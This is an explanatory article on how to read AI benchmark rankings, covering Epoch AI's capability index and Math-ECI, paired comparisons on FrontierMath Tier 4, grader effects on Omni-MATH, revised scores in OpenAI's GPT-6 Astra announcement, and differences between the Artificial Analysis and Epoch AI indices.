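The scale's zero and the size of a point are arbitrary. Adding 50 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Doubling them all and halving the slopes would also leave the scores unchanged. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150 on both the general index and Math-ECI. Astra scores 170 on Math-ECI, which is as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

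Because Epoch AI fixes the scores of the same two models in every version of the index, Math-ECI can't show whether AI has improved faster in mathematics than in other subjects.

On any one benchmark, a given increase in points multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. A ten-point increase multiplies the odds by about eight on ARC-AGI and about two on WeirdML. When a score is already near 100%, even multiplying the odds by a large factor adds little to it. The formula predicts 98.0% on ARC-AGI for a model at 164 and 98.7% for a model at 166, so a benchmark this close to saturation is almost useless for telling the two apart.

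Epoch AI calculates the index only from the scores of AI models, so the scale includes no humans. Its website compares the index to an IQ test, but IQ is defined by how a large sample of people scored, while an ECI of 130 is the level of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The index's closest link to human performance is a rough correspondence with the "time horizon" measured by the evaluator METR, which is based on how long tasks take people. According to Epoch AI, when the index launched, five points corresponded to about a doubling of the length of task that a model could complete. That relationship can't be used to place a mathematician on Math-ECI.

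The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab did add groups of people to a version of the scale, but with very little human data.

Scores also change over time. By November, Astra's general ECI had risen from 166 to 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI recalculates every score when new results come in. It had also just switched to a Bayesian method, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. Scores from September and November are therefore not comparable.

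The Bayesian method estimates how likely one model is to be better than another. In November it gave Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. A ranked list would place Astra above both models without showing how much less certain the second comparison is.

### Comparing two systems on the same problems

A simpler way to compare two systems that have attempted the same problems is to count the problems that only system A solved and those that only system B solved. Problems that both solved or both failed don't help show which is better. If the systems are equally good, each problem that only one of them solved is equally likely to have been solved by A or B.

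On the 41 private problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4, a score of 97.6% is 40 solutions and a score of 95% is 39. If the lower-scoring system also failed the problem that the leader missed, only one problem was solved by one system and not the other. If it solved that problem, there were three such problems, and the leader solved two of them. In either case, if chance had decided which system solved each of these problems, one system would always have led by at least one, so a lead of this size is practically no evidence that the leader is better.

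A larger gap can be informative, but how informative depends on which problems each system solved. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 83%, or 34 problems, against Astra's 40. The problems that only one of the two solved therefore split either 6 to 0 or 7 to 1 in Astra's favor. Two equally good systems would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time in the first case and 7% in the second. Claude Opus 5 solved 30 problems (73.2%), ten fewer than Astra, and the corresponding chance is below 1% in either case.

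Calculating a separate confidence interval for each score would be less sensitive. The Wilson intervals overlap, at 87 to 99.6% for Astra and 69 to 91% for Sol. Each interval allows for the chance that a system got an easy set of problems, but both systems got the same set.

The same method shows that a ten-problem test can establish little about which system is better. ProofCouncil led GPT-6 Astra nine to seven in First Proof's October batch, but two equally good systems would produce such a split at least half the time.

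### How a grader can change the order

Faulty answer keys mostly preserved the order of models on FrontierMath, because every model lost credit on the same problems. A faulty grader, however, can lower some models' scores more than others'.

In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) studied Omni-MATH, a benchmark of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. Its developers had trained an AI model, Omni-Judge, to decide whether an answer matches the key. A mathematician reviewed all the problems and edited 647. The researchers set aside 247 that an answer key can't grade properly, such as those that ask for a proof or refer to a missing picture. They called the revised benchmark Omni-MATH-2.

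Five leading models then answered the remaining 4,181 problems, and Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini each graded the same answers. Switching from Omni-Judge to GPT-5 mini moved Gemini 3 Pro up to first place and substantially changed the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The scores of GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking hardly changed.

The judges disagreed most on the hardest quarter of the problems. There, Omni-Judge scored three models 7 to 12 percentage points lower than GPT-5 mini did, and scored the other two models 2 to 4 points higher. Differences that large can easily change the ranking of models with similar scores.

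To find out which judge was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 disagreements over GPT-5's answers. Fourteen came from errors in the benchmark. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the others, usually because it treated equal expressions as different. In one case, the answer key gave a sum, and Omni-Judge marked the model wrong for correctly simplifying it to n(n+1)/3, rounded up.

On these 4,181 problems, the mathematicians checked only disagreements over GPT-5's answers, so the error rate may differ for the other models. The researchers also checked all 176 disagreements over the five models' answers to the 247 problems they had set aside. Omni-Judge was wrong in 64.8% of those and GPT-5 mini in 6.8%, while the rest were too ambiguous to judge or had no answer in the key. GPT-5 mini's mistakes include following the key when the key is wrong. The change of judge helped a Google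 model most, which is some evidence that GPT-5 mini does not favour GPT-5, although OpenAI makes both. The new ranking is probably more accurate.

### Scores that changed within a day

The ranking of models can change even between versions of a single company's announcement. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived versions of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. Astra's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 stayed at 97.6%, but the scores for two other models changed. The number of problems, out of 41, is in brackets.

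| Version of the page | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early afternoon, 3 September | 87.8% (36) | 83% (34) | Fable 5.1 |
| Late afternoon, 3 September | 78% (32) | 80.5% (33) | Sol |
| 4 September | 83% (34) | 83% (34) | Neither |

A later version gives Fable 5.1 87.8% again. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. The scores in the table changed by at most four problems, but that was enough to reverse the order of these two models. Astra would have ranked first with any of these figures.

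Reasoning effort can matter more. OpenAI raised Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then said it was considering restoring the lower score because the higher one came from an effort level that customers couldn't buy.

A harness can also change the size of a model's lead without changing its rank. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, Astra scored 63% with the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9% with a more powerful one. The lower score was still the best of any publicly released model.

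Rankings by score also leave out cost. Astra and Fable 5.1 tied in a test by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis (2026), but Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63. At those prices, a fixed budget would cover more than twice as many tasks with Astra. At its lowest effort level, Astra cost $0.82 per task.

### One model, two indices

Artificial Analysis ranks models by its Intelligence Index, a weighted combination of tests. In September 2026 it placed Astra differently than Epoch AI did, and it changed the order of the models within days.

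| Index | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index v4.1.1, in OpenAI's announcement | 65.7 | 61.2 | Fourth of the six models listed |
| Intelligence Index v4.2, 4 September | First | Second | Second |
| Intelligence Index v4.3, by 9 September | 53 | 53 | Joint first |
| General ECI, 16 September | 164 | 166 | First |

Astra rose because the tests changed. For version 4.2, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, because it was saturated. All six models in OpenAI's announcement scored between 92.6% and 96% on it. Version 4.2 also added two tests of office work and gave more weight to private problems, which are harder to train for. In version 4.3, Artificial Analysis brought in a harder version of a programming test and replaced a banking test with one on business software. Astra led on both new tests.

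These were sensible changes, and they show how much a close ranking depends on what evaluators include. The order also varies within Epoch AI's own data. Barry and Lee put Fable 5.1 ahead of Astra, 167 to 164, on its software engineering benchmarks, while Astra leads on the general index.

The two organisations' disagreement was probably not due to chance, because Epoch AI later put the probability that Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 at 99%. Their indices combine different tasks. None of the ten or so tests in the Intelligence Index is purely about mathematics, so Math-ECI is a better guide for someone choosing a model for mathematics, though the individual benchmarks are also worth checking.

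Some of the scores used in the ECI come from the companies that make the models, which may publish only their better results. Epoch AI reduces this problem by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. Companies can also train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which would raise the index without a matching gain in ability.

### What a first place supports

Astra's September results support the claim that it outperformed the other models on the mathematics benchmarks Epoch AI had chosen, under the settings and graders used to produce those scores. Such a claim is stronger when the lead is large and the same model wins under several set-ups.

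Ranking first among models doesn't show how well a model would do a person's job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, not even the two at the top of the ECI. The tasks were not mathematical, so the result is weak evidence of how the same models compare with mathematicians.

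MathArena's "top 1%" referred to students who had taken the same exams, whereas the Math-ECI scale doesn't include mathematicians. To add them, evaluators would need their scores on several of the scale's benchmarks under stated conditions. Without those scores, Astra's 170 doesn't show how it compares with people. It could have been the same if every model in the ranking were worse than a typical graduate student, or if every one were better than the best living mathematician.
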